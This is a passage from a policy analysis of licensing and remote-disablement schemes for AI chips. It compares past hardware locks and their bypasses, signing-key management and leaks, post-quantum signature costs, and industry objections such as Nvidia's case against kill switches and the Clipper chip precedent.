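Nvidia has also restricted how its gaming cards communicate, which is a closer parallel to a cluster cap. Its drivers prevented RTX 4090 cards from exchanging data directly, although the hardware could do it. This hindered academic labs and small companies that wanted to do AI work on cheap cards. In June 2024, about 20 months after the card's launch, the startup Tiny Corp. published a modified driver that removed the restriction. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware export controls, cites reports that Chinese groups were using these cards for AI and warns that such drivers could make improvised Chinese data centers more effective.

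A limit on direct links would be harder to remove if it were part of the silicon. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests tamper-resistant bandwidth limits on consumer cards, so that governments could exempt gaming hardware from export controls. Ansari considers it feasible in the near term to put the limit in equipment outside the chip instead.

Nvidia's newer cards for China have limits aimed at AI. Before the RTX 5090D was released, a forum user said that it locked itself after three seconds of certain workloads and would not work with other cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. This is weak evidence. Jon Peddie Research reported in 2026 that a later version, the RTX 5090 D v2, had its AI speed locked in firmware. China then banned the card, ending its sales before anyone could learn how long the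 lock would last.

### Paying to unlock a processor

Intel twice sold processors with working features that customers had to pay extra to switch on. The Intel Upgrade Service began in 2010 with a cheap desktop chip, the Pentium G6950. For about $50, a buyer received a code that unlocked extra cache memory and let each core handle two streams of instructions. Many customers resented paying to use parts they had already bought, and Intel dropped the service the next year.

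The second attempt, Intel On Demand, applied to server processors starting in early 2023. Customers bought a license to activate features such as circuits that speed up encryption or data transfer. Supporters of AI chip licensing, including O'Gara and colleagues, cited it as a precedent.

That precedent has largely disappeared. Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it, according to TechSpot. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors also lack the feature. Intel had mostly stopped talking about the program before it ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, and gave little public explanation. TechRadar attributes its end to customers who refused to pay for dormant silicon.

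No public break of Intel On Demand is widely known, but this is weak evidence that it is secure. Few people had a reason to attack it, because the processor ran well without the locked features. An AI chip would be nearly worthless without its license, so its owner would have a stronger reason to attack the license check. On Demand shows that a chipmaker can ship a license check in server processors, and that buyers who have a choice may not accept one.

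Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which is still on sale, is closer to a renewable license. It lets several virtual machines share one data-center GPU. Each machine borrows a license from a server, for one day by default, and renews it automatically. Without a license, the virtual GPU runs at full speed for about 20 minutes before the software begins to slow it down. The license server can sit on the customer's own network, so the software also suits isolated sites.

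Hobbyists got around parts of Nvidia's licensing system. In 2021 they published a tool that made the driver treat some consumer cards as data-center models, and others later wrote substitutes for the license server. Nvidia still kept selling licenses to businesses, probably because a business needs technical support and wouldn't risk a contract dispute to save the fee.

### Locks that lasted longer

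Apple restricts which software an iPhone will run and who can read the data on it. Its secure boot begins with permanent code in the chip, and a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, guards the encryption keys. *Apples and Cars* (2022) notes that Apple's design assumes an attacker can reach the inside of the chip, and that the Secure Enclave monitors its power and clock for signs of tampering. Makers of confidential-computing servers, by contrast, don't promise protection against most physical attacks.

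Hobbyists try to break into iPhones to install their own software, and police and spies do so to get the data. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites rewards of up to $2 million for reporting a serious flaw and describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers find flaws and Apple repairs them. Apple can fix some flaws only in new chips. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, which exploits such a flaw in the permanent startup code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. However, an attacker has to connect a cable to the phone and repeat the attack after every restart.

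The Secure Enclave itself has a better record. CNAS calls it highly reliable, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up in recent years. There has been a long series of iPhone exploits, but many of them defeated the phone's main software without extracting keys from the security processor.

The lock on Microsoft's Xbox One, a game console released in 2013, went unbroken for over 12 years. It prevented owners from running unapproved software, including pirated games. Microsoft security engineer Tony Chen explained the design in a public talk in 2019, and the lock remained secure for years afterward. In March 2026, researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which disturbs the chip's voltage while it runs its permanent startup code (Pure Xbox, 2026). Microsoft can't repair that code on existing consoles.

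TechSpot (2026) calls Bliss the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defenses. The attack needs two precisely timed disturbances, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) says it is impractical for widespread use and works only on the original model. The 12 years may slightly overstate the strength of the defenses. Hobbyists and pirates had less reason to attack the console because Microsoft let owners run homemade software in an official developer mode, and many of its games were also available on PCs.

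On 31 December 2025, someone published what appeared to be secret keys from the PlayStation 5's processor, according to Notebookcheck (2026). The keys don't unlock the console, but they could help attackers decrypt and study its startup code. Because the keys are fixed in the hardware, Sony can change them only in consoles it has yet to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*.

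### What made a lock durable?

| Lock | What it checks | Time until a public break | Can other owners copy the break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite Hash Rate | whether the work looks like Ethereum mining | under 3 weeks for the faulty driver, 14 months for a full unlock | yes, by download |
| Direct links on the RTX 4090 | whether the driver permits them | about 20 months | yes, by download |
| Intel On Demand | whether the customer has bought a license | none widely known in nearly 3 years | not applicable |
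| iPhone | Apple's signature | repeated breaks, many repaired by updates | often, until the next update |
| Xbox One | Microsoft's signature | over 12 years | only with hardware work on each console |

The locks that lasted longest check for permission, using a signature whose validity doesn't depend on what the software does. When a limit relies on recognizing the workload, the chip's owner can try to mislead the detection. Ethereum mining should have been easy to recognize, because every miner ran the same published algorithm. AI training varies far more and changes every year. NiceHash never explained how its final unlock worked, so it may not have involved misleading the detection, but the dual-mining option worked because the limit covered only one kind of work. This favors a plain operating license over rules that depend on what the chip is computing.

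Hardware signature checks can't enforce a limit by themselves. The RTX 3060's checks correctly confirmed that the faulty driver came from Nvidia, but couldn't confirm that it contained the limit. Licensing firmware for existing AI chips would carry the same risk, on top of the physical attacks that Petrie acknowledges.

Phone and console owners also have reasons to install updates, such as new apps and online games. A miner needed only one driver that worked, and an AI company can train for months on old firmware. The license would have to give the company a reason to update, as in the CNAS design, where the chip stops working if its firmware is out of date.

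The manufacturer's own interests matter too. When customers get around their locks, Apple and Microsoft lose money through lost app sales or pirated games. Nvidia was paid for an RTX 3060 whether a gamer or a miner bought it, although it hoped to sell miners a different product. A lock on a licensed AI chip would serve a regulator, and the chipmaker would bear the cost. CNAS proposes to give chipmakers an incentive by promising them access to export markets if they build in the required security features.

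### Richer attackers, but fewer owners

AI chips would attract attackers with much more money. If a comparable chip rents for $2 an hour, a year's use of 10,000 unlocked chips is worth:

**10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $175 million**

That is nearly 90 times Apple's top reward for reporting a flaw, and a state might value a forbidden model at far more than the rent. Rohlf therefore warns against reading too much into the Secure Enclave's record, because an adversary would invest much more in defeating export controls than anyone invests in unlocking phones.

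The authority might also take longer to learn of a break. Mining companies advertised their unlocks, and Gaasedelen presented his at a conference. A government that unlocked its AI chips would hide both the method and its existence. The table gives the dates of public breaks, and private ones may have come earlier.

In other respects, a regulator of AI chips would be better placed than Nvidia was. Nvidia couldn't visit millions of homes to see who was mining, and a miner who installed NiceHash risked very little. The largest AI clusters have few owners, who usually want to buy more chips and whose data centers are hard to hide. A regulator could inspect them, fine them or stop their next delivery. But a software unlock leaves no physical sign of tampering, so inspectors would also need a trustworthy way to check the firmware.

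AI chips have also been less exposed to attacks by their owners. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to stress-test their products. The report adds that Nvidia's leading AI chips lack a dedicated security module and instead use a processor that also handles other tasks. CNAS has proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips, which would at least show how their security compares with that of phones.

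Microsoft designed the Xbox One using lessons from the Xbox 360, which attackers had defeated with another hardware glitch. Designers of the first licensed AI chips would have no earlier generation to learn from, and many of the chips would still be running years after someone found their first serious flaw.

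## Who would hold the keys, and what if they were stolen or misused?

An owner with a copy of the issuing authority's signing key wouldn't have to break into any chips, because the key could produce a valid license for every one of them. The authority could also abuse the key itself, by withholding licenses from owners who have broken no rule. A licensing scheme has to guard against four separate failures:

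| Failure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can license every chip that holds the matching public key |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | The chips stop permanently once their allowances run out |
| The authority refuses renewals to punish or coerce | The chosen owners' chips stop until the authority relents |
| Someone signs a malicious firmware update | Chips that install it could stop, leak data or ignore the license check |

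Protecting against one failure often makes another more likely. Backup copies of a key prevent its loss but give thieves more places to steal it from. If several parties have to sign each license, a thief needs several keys, but each party may gain the power to block renewals.

Theft is probably the hardest of the four to notice. A thief could sign licenses on a laptop without contacting the authority. The authority would see only that renewal requests from some chips had stopped, which also happens when owners switch chips off.

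Petrie's 2025 off-switch proposal doesn't settle who should authorize chips, but lists domestic regulators and groups of states as options. The manufacturer would be the simplest choice because it already signs the firmware. However, its home government could order it to refuse renewals, so foreign buyers would depend on that government's goodwill. Aarne and Petrie consider licenses issued by the government of the country where a chip operates. These would help that government control companies and thieves, but couldn't limit its use of its own chips.

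### A key that nobody can change

Petrie's design stores the public key in mask ROM, memory that is built into the chip's circuitry and can't be rewritten after manufacture. An attacker therefore can't swap in a different public key and sign licenses with the matching private key. Building the key into the circuitry also reduces the risk of someone at the factory loading the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

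The authority can't change the public key in a chip either. If a thief copies the signing key, every chip with the matching public key will accept the thief's licenses for as long as the chip works. A designer could build in several public keys and let the authority retire one with a signed message. But the owner carries all messages to the chip, and an owner who is using a stolen key has no reason to deliver that message.

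Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips its own key to limit the damage from a stolen one. If a million reference chips shared one key, a thief could license all of them and, if a network could connect them, reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.9 days. If the chips were split into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would license only 10,000 chips, which would need 289 days to reach the same total.

This works only if the authority stores the keys separately, since a thief who got into a vault with all 100 would have the same power as before. Small batches are also poorly suited to mask ROM, because each new key requires changing at least one of the masks that print the circuit. With more keys, the authority is more likely to lose one. If each key had a 0.1% chance of permanent loss, the authority would have about a 9.5% chance of losing at least one of the 100, although each loss would disable only 1%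 of the chips.

### Requiring several signatures

Under *k-of-n* control, n parties each hold a key, and the chip accepts a license only if at least k of them have approved it. The chip could check k separate signatures. With three signatures on every license, the issuing load calculated earlier for a million chips would triple to about 693,000 signatures a second. Or the holders could run a joint calculation that produces a single signature without assembling the full key. That keeps the check on the chip small, but the holders' computers have to be coordinated for every license.

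Suppose there are five holders. Over the life of the chips, each has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief. Each also has a 5% chance of becoming unable or unwilling to sign. If all these events are independent, the chance that thieves obtain at least three of the five keys is:

**10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%**

The same sum gives the chance of blocked renewals, because three absent holders would leave only two to sign. Other rules shift the risk from one failure to the other:

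| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can sign licenses | Chance of blocked renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes theft about 39 times less likely but blocked renewals about 20 times more likely. Any buyer would find it hard to accept a 2.3% chance that all the chips stop. But a holder who refuses to sign may change its mind, while a stolen key can't be taken back. Adding more holders reduces both risks but means persuading more parties.

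The independence assumption is doubtful, because all five holders might keep their keys in the same model of security device or run the same signing software. If there were also a 1% chance of a shared flaw that exposed every key at once, the risk of theft would be about 1.1% with three signatures and 1.0% with four, so the extra signature would barely reduce the risk. Refusals would also tend to coincide, because allied governments often act as a group. If three of the five holders belonged to one alliance, a three-of-five rule would give that alliance control.

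Joint signing also offers little protection against false information. Renewals would be automatic, so if all five holders rely on the same register of chips, an attacker who alters the register could get genuine signatures from all five.

### How rivals would approve an update

Petrie and Aarne apply joint signing to updates for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. They give the procedure as a short program:

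1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the attached signatures and skips any from a party that isn't on its list.
3. It also skips a second signature from a party it has already counted.
4. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint, using that party's public key.
5. It accepts the update as soon as it has k valid signatures, and otherwise rejects it.

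An update can also change the list of parties or the number of signatures needed. This lets the parties replace a stolen key, but under a three-of-five rule, three parties could also permanently remove the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for an update to the whole system than for a small change to a setting within a fixed range.

The signatures prove that k parties approved the update, but all k might have missed the same hidden flaw. If updates were voluntary, owners could refuse any they distrusted. But Petrie and Aarne would have each license set a minimum firmware version. As in the CNAS design, owners would have to install even a malicious update or lose the use of their chips.

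For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie start from a simple arrangement in which a few major states or blocs must all sign every change to the rules. Any member can then block an abusive rule, but also a sensible one, so the most risk-tolerant member sets the level of caution for everyone.

Updates in this arrangement expire, which makes each member's veto more dangerous. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of members, perhaps just one, postpone the expiry of the current update.

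A state could also cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for use in a hidden data center. Chips running on the extension couldn't detect that newer rules existed. If extensions needed signatures from two of three states, one state couldn't do this alone, but two could threaten to shut down the third's chips. Chips could also report which version of the rules they are running, although a state could claim to have lost the chips that didn't report.

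A more thorough fix would put each state's signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Aarne and Petrie also consider majority voting in which some states have more votes than others. A major state would want enough votes to block a rule aimed at its own chips. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, the state needs n−k+1 votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n−k, but that would leave the other states with k votes, enough to pass the rule. If four votes out of five are required, for example, the state needs two to block it.

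### When real signing keys leaked

Companies with strong reasons to protect their signing keys have repeatedly lost control of them.

| Case | What leaked | Scope | How fast could anyone revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, February 2022 | Two expired certificates for signing Windows software | Windows computers that still accepted them | Criminals signed malware within days, and administrators had to block it themselves |
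| MSI, 2023 | Keys for signing firmware and for Intel Boot Guard | Firmware for 57 products, Boot Guard on 116 | Not at all for Boot Guard on machines already sold |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A key for signing login tokens | Email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations | About two weeks after the victims raised the alarm |
| PKfail, July 2024 | A test key that computer makers had shipped in real products | Hundreds of models from several makers | Model by model, through firmware updates |

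In the Nvidia case, the hacking group Lapsus$, whose members included teenagers, stole company data and demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit on its gaming cards. The stolen certificates were for Windows programs and drivers, not for the firmware on Nvidia's chips, so they didn't unlock the cards. But criminals could still use the certificates years after they had expired, because Windows made an exception for some older drivers.

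The closest precedent for a licensed chip is the theft of MSI's private keys for Boot Guard, a secure-boot system for PCs. With Boot Guard, a computer maker burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses that nobody can reset. After extortionists broke into MSI and published its private keys, anyone who had them could sign firmware that the affected computers would accept, and MSI could protect only new models. In 2025, it emerged that Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands, had left private Boot Guard keys in an update package.

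PKfail resulted from basic carelessness. The private half of a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST" appeared in a public code repository in December 2022, protected only by a four-character password. The security company Binarly announced the problem in July 2024. By then, manufacturers had been shipping products with such test keys for about 12 years.

Microsoft replaced its key much faster because its own servers did the checking. But the key dated from 2016 and should have been retired by 2021. Hackers linked to China used it to read the email of senior US officials, and Microsoft never established how they got it.

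An issuing authority could be more careful than these companies. It could divide its keys among several parties and keep them in certified security devices, as Petrie recommends. But it would have to sign licenses around the clock, so it couldn't isolate all its keys from computers that handle outside requests. It would also attract the kind of attacker that defeated Microsoft.

### What would protect owners from a lockout?

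A buyer will want some assurance that its chips can't all stop because of a political quarrel. Every such assurance gives up some enforcement.

The authority could guarantee each owner a minimum speed, such as a tenth of normal, that no one could withdraw. Hospitals and universities could then keep some services running. But a state with a million reference chips would still have the computing power of 100,000, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A 1% guarantee would lengthen the same run to 289 days, but it would make many ordinary users' chips almost useless. As with a baseline ruleset, the authority also couldn't force owners to fix a flaw in the guaranteed mode.

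Owners could also place spare licenses in *escrow*, meaning that a neutral third party keeps them and releases them only under agreed conditions. Like emergency licenses, these would need serial numbers instead of nonces. If the third party held 90 days of licenses for 100,000 reference chips, it could release:

**100,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP**

The licenses held in escrow would keep a national AI service running through a three-month dispute. They would also be enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the authority would depend heavily on the escrow agent's judgment. An agent in the buyer's own country might not be able to resist its government, and one abroad might not release the licenses when the buyer needed them.

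A *local override* would let a buyer's government unlock its chips with its own key. This offers the strongest protection against a foreign shutdown, but it gives up all outside control over how that government uses the chips. Smugglers and companies would still find the chips hard to use without the government's help. A designer could make the override slow and easy to detect. For instance, the chip could burn a fuse that inspectors can read, then wait a month before unlocking. This would give other states some warning if their inspectors still had access.

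Aarne and Petrie suggest a less drastic option in which a license from any one of several major states is enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. With five states, the chance of blocked renewals is negligible, but under the earlier assumptions thieves would have a 23% chance of obtaining a usable key, because any one of the five keys would work. Each state could also license its own forbidden projects. The arrangement would suit a campaign against smuggling much better than a treaty that limits what the five states themselves can train.

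Another option is to require a vote before the authority disables anyone's chips. This is difficult to combine with renewable licenses, because the authority can disable a chip by not renewing its license. The key holders could promise to renew automatically unless a majority voted to stop, but the chips couldn't enforce that promise. Chips that ran until they received a jointly signed order to stop would enforce the voting requirement, but their owners could block the order.

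Some people might want to keep the power to block. Aarne and Petrie point out that if each major state can stop the chips, AI development can continue only if they all consent. They think this would be more workable if it applied only to chips used for research and development, while chips serving finished models kept a guaranteed minimum.

### Will the signatures last as long as the chips?

An attacker who could calculate the signing key from the public key would not need to steal it. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. Experts have long considered this calculation impractical on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could do it, but nobody has built one. *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？*, a Chinese newspaper article (胡, 2026), reports that in March 2026 Google researchers and others published an estimate of the quantum resources needed to break the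 elliptic curves used in blockchains, but withheld the details of the method.

AI has since created a more urgent problem. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected. They didn't name the vulnerable methods.

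The New York Times then reported that the weakness affects a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography and that exploiting it doesn't require a quantum computer, according to Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (2026). It is still unclear how much computing an attack would take.

The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and cryptography engineers disagree about what this implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the very common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Latacora (2026) agrees in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026*. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with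 keys?*, also notes that the NSA typically recommends only one method of each type, so leaving a method out doesn't mean it is insecure. The newspaper report fits Valsorda's reading better, though a "weaker version" could also mean something other than the 256-bit curves.

Petrie doesn't specify an elliptic curve. If the chips used a broken one, anyone could calculate the signing keys and license every security block that relied on that curve, without stealing anything or touching the hardware. Joint signing wouldn't help, because an attacker could calculate every holder's key.

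Software can respond to such a discovery fairly quickly. On 15 March 2027, less than four months after the NSA's announcement, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the most common 256-bit curve, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). A chip with the same kind of key in its circuitry would stay vulnerable until its owner scrapped it. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the NSA's top priorities. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

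Nobody has manufactured Petrie's security blocks, so there is still time to choose another method, but it would probably make them bigger. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for signatures, works with lists of 256 numbers of 23 bits each. At six transistors per bit, storing just one list would take:

**256 × 23 × 6 ≈ 35,000 transistors**

Petrie budgets 40,000 for the whole block. The signatures are also longer. At the highest security level, each takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. A company with 20,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would have to load about 925 gigabytes of licenses at every renewal, or 93 megabytes of signatures if all the blocks on each chip shared one signature. FlexHEG would adapt more easily, because its guarantee processor is a small computer with room for larger programs. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant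 signatures for its updates.

ML-DSA may eventually need replacing too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind it. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one describes a faster way for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA and a related encryption standard, and the other three support the security of this type of cryptography. Latacora notes that the speed-up appears only on much larger problems than the standards use. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, which matters for a key that nobody can change.

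*Hash-based signatures* rely only on hash functions, which computers use to make fingerprints of data, and the US government already approves some of them for firmware. But in the compact versions, each key can sign only a limited number of times. The largest standard single key allows about 33.5 million signatures. With batching, a million chips would need 23 signatures a second, which would use up that key in 17 days. Combining keys in layers raises the limit. A harder problem is that the signer must never use the same position in the key twice, or outsiders may be able to forge signatures. Restoring an old backup could cause such reuse, so backups would need extra safeguards.

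Petrie's mix of different blocks offers some protection, because those with a shared secret key don't depend on elliptic curves. But if every block on a million chips had its own 32-byte secret, the authority would have to guard 320 gigabytes of secrets, and anyone who copied them could license those blocks. Since a chip would need licenses for every kind of block, a thief would have to defeat all the methods to use the chip freely. But losing the secrets for just one kind of block could also disable the chip.

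## Why do chipmakers and governments object to remote disablement, and what does the law require?

Joint signatures, escrow and guaranteed minimum speeds would make a lockout less likely, but many chipmakers and foreign buyers object to anyone outside the data center being able to stop the chips at all. The issue became a commercial problem for Nvidia in the summer of 2025, when Chinese officials raised suspicions that a chip it was already selling could be shut down remotely.

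### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China and weakened it to comply with US export controls. In April 2025 the US government halted sales by requiring an export license, which permits shipment but doesn't affect whether a chip runs. In mid-July it agreed to let sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

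In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop them from booting if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. A Senate bill from the same month would have ordered a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. Congress had passed neither bill.

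Within weeks of the summons, Chinese officials were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia was telling suppliers to stop work on it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The US later allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, but by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling those to China too. It had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

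China had wanted to replace American chips for years, and in April the US had shown that it could cut off the supply without a kill switch, so fear of one was probably not the main cause. Sales at Cambricon, a Chinese maker of AI chips, had already grown more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, before the summons. The accusation may have been a pretext. Still, although no licensed chip existed, proposals alone gave a foreign regulator something to cite.

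A renewable license would also let the US restrict chips after they have been delivered. An export ban only stops new deliveries, so a country can prepare for one by stockpiling chips. The stockpile would be little use if every chip needed a license from the country that imposed the ban.

Governments have seen remote disablement work on other machines. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine, and that some of it reached Chechnya, where it wouldn't start because someone had locked it remotely. Even a government that welcomed this result might wonder who could lock the American machines it buys.

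### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia replied in August 2025, days after the summons, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that the company's chips contain any of the three and opposes adding them. Nvidia had Chinese sales to protect, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

Nvidia mainly objects that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It argues that good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can bring down a system, and that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia says its GPUs are used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, among other things.

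Most of that list is irrelevant, because the licensing proposals concern data-center accelerators. Nvidia also aims its criticism at controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". A buyer would know about a license from the sales contract, but consent is more doubtful, since a buyer can't really refuse a lock that every manufacturer has to include.

Nvidia already has some central control over these chips. It signs their firmware, so a stolen signing key or a bad update is a risk to all of them. Its optional virtual GPU software also slows down when a customer has no valid license.

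What a hacker would gain depends on the design. With a renewable license, a thief couldn't use a stolen signing key to stop anyone's chips, but an attack on the issuing service could stop them, and Nvidia is right that the service would be an attractive target. With one-day licenses, an extortionist who kept the issuer offline for 12 hours would stop about half the chips.

### Was the Clipper chip the same thing?

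Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The NSA designed it to encrypt phone calls strongly while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government split a copy between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent the call's temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could collect the two halves of the chip's key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

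In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. The receiving chip checked the block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random forgery had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try forgeries until one passed, then use the encryption without giving investigators a usable key. This took about 42 minutes on average with a related chip, which was too slow for starting a phone call but would have worked for email. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996.

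Nvidia says the Clipper chip's flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. But Blaze's attack helped users escape surveillance and did not give outsiders access to anyone's calls. It is therefore better evidence that owners will bypass a chip's restrictions than that hackers will exploit those restrictions to harm owners.

Buyers knew about Clipper, just as they would know about a license, so their knowledge doesn't defeat the analogy. The larger difference is that a license-signing key can't decrypt anything, while someone who stole both halves of a Clipper key could have listened to that phone's calls, including old recordings. But a license is harder on its user if the keys are lost, because chips that need renewals would stop, while Clipper phones would have kept working even if the two agencies had lost every key they held.

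The Clipper chip is most useful as a commercial warning, because foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap when they could buy alternatives without that access.

### Would customers buy from someone else?

The US chip industry made this argument before the dispute over the H20. In response to the Commerce Department's 2023 request for ideas on limiting clusters, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US industry's revenue, warned that "on-chip governance" would have "yet another chilling effect" on sales, because buyers would worry about privacy and about the US government monitoring how they used their chips. Chipmakers would also have to pay to design the mechanism.

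The association added that the industry ships over a trillion semiconductors a year and that tracking them this way was highly unlikely to work. But the request concerned only advanced AI chips, and it asked mainly about limits on connecting them. By the estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite, high-end data-center AI chips make up less than 0.00025% of production:

**1 trillion × 0.00025% = 2.5 million chips**

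Keeping track of 2.5 million expensive chips is a large job, but airlines and car makers keep records on that scale.

Chipmakers' argument about sales is stronger. Overseas customers buy more than 80% of US semiconductors, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and that revenue pays for research. The association says some foreign customers already avoid American parts that no export rule covers, because they fear delays under current or future rules they can't fully understand. If only American companies had to fit locks, foreign rivals could advertise chips without them.

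These figures cover all semiconductors, and customers for leading AI accelerators have fewer alternatives than customers for ordinary chips. Supporters also reply that a lock could open markets. The *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025), the Senate bill from May 2025, suggested that security features could allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. This is plausible for a country that can't get many American chips today, since a locked chip is better than none, but an ally that can already buy as many unlocked chips as it wants would gain nothing.

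Privacy is a weaker objection to licensing than to tracking, because a license request needn't reveal what a chip computes or where it is. If the licensing authority also required usage reports or locations, it would learn much more, and buyers would have good reason to ask how it used that information.

### Reliability, liability and ownership

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a better precedent than Clipper for Nvidia's worry about single points of failure. Customers had chosen to let CrowdStrike, a security company they trusted, update their machines. Without any attack, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

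Such losses can be hard to recover. In the dispute that followed, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. The owner of a licensed chip might recover even less from a government issuer, because US law largely shields federal agencies from damages claims over discretionary decisions.

Lawmakers could require compensation, and for the chips themselves it wouldn't be very expensive. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the lost rent from a million chips in a 12-hour shutdown is:

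**1,000,000 × $2 × 12 = $24 million**

A fund that paid for one such failure a year would need $24 per chip, compared with about $17,500 in yearly rent. But the fund wouldn't cover the losses of people who depended on those chips. A hospital, or a developer that missed a product launch, could lose far more than the rent. A politically motivated shutdown could also last for months, and the government behind it would be unlikely to pay.

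To argue that a kill switch undermines ownership, Nvidia compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders install a similar device, which stops a car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that about two million cars had them. Some borrowers said they had been shut out of their cars when their payments were up to date, or that their cars had shut down at dangerous moments. So buyers will accept such a device when they have few other options, and the people who control it make mistakes.

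A car loan ends, though, and the lender then has no reason to keep using the device. The buyer of a licensed chip could pay the full price and still need permission every week for as long as the chip worked. That is closer to a lease, and it would affect the chip's value. Companies that rent out computing power have borrowed billions of dollars using their GPUs as collateral. Before lending against licensed chips, a bank would want to know that it could get them licensed again if it repossessed them. Anyone buying them secondhand would want the same assurance.

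### Finding a chip without stopping it

In much of the public argument, people confuse disabling a chip with locating it. A location check only shows that a chip may have moved, and the chip keeps computing unless another mechanism stops it.

The most discussed method uses *pings*. A trusted server sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds:

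**10 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 300 kilometers per millisecond = 1,500 kilometers**

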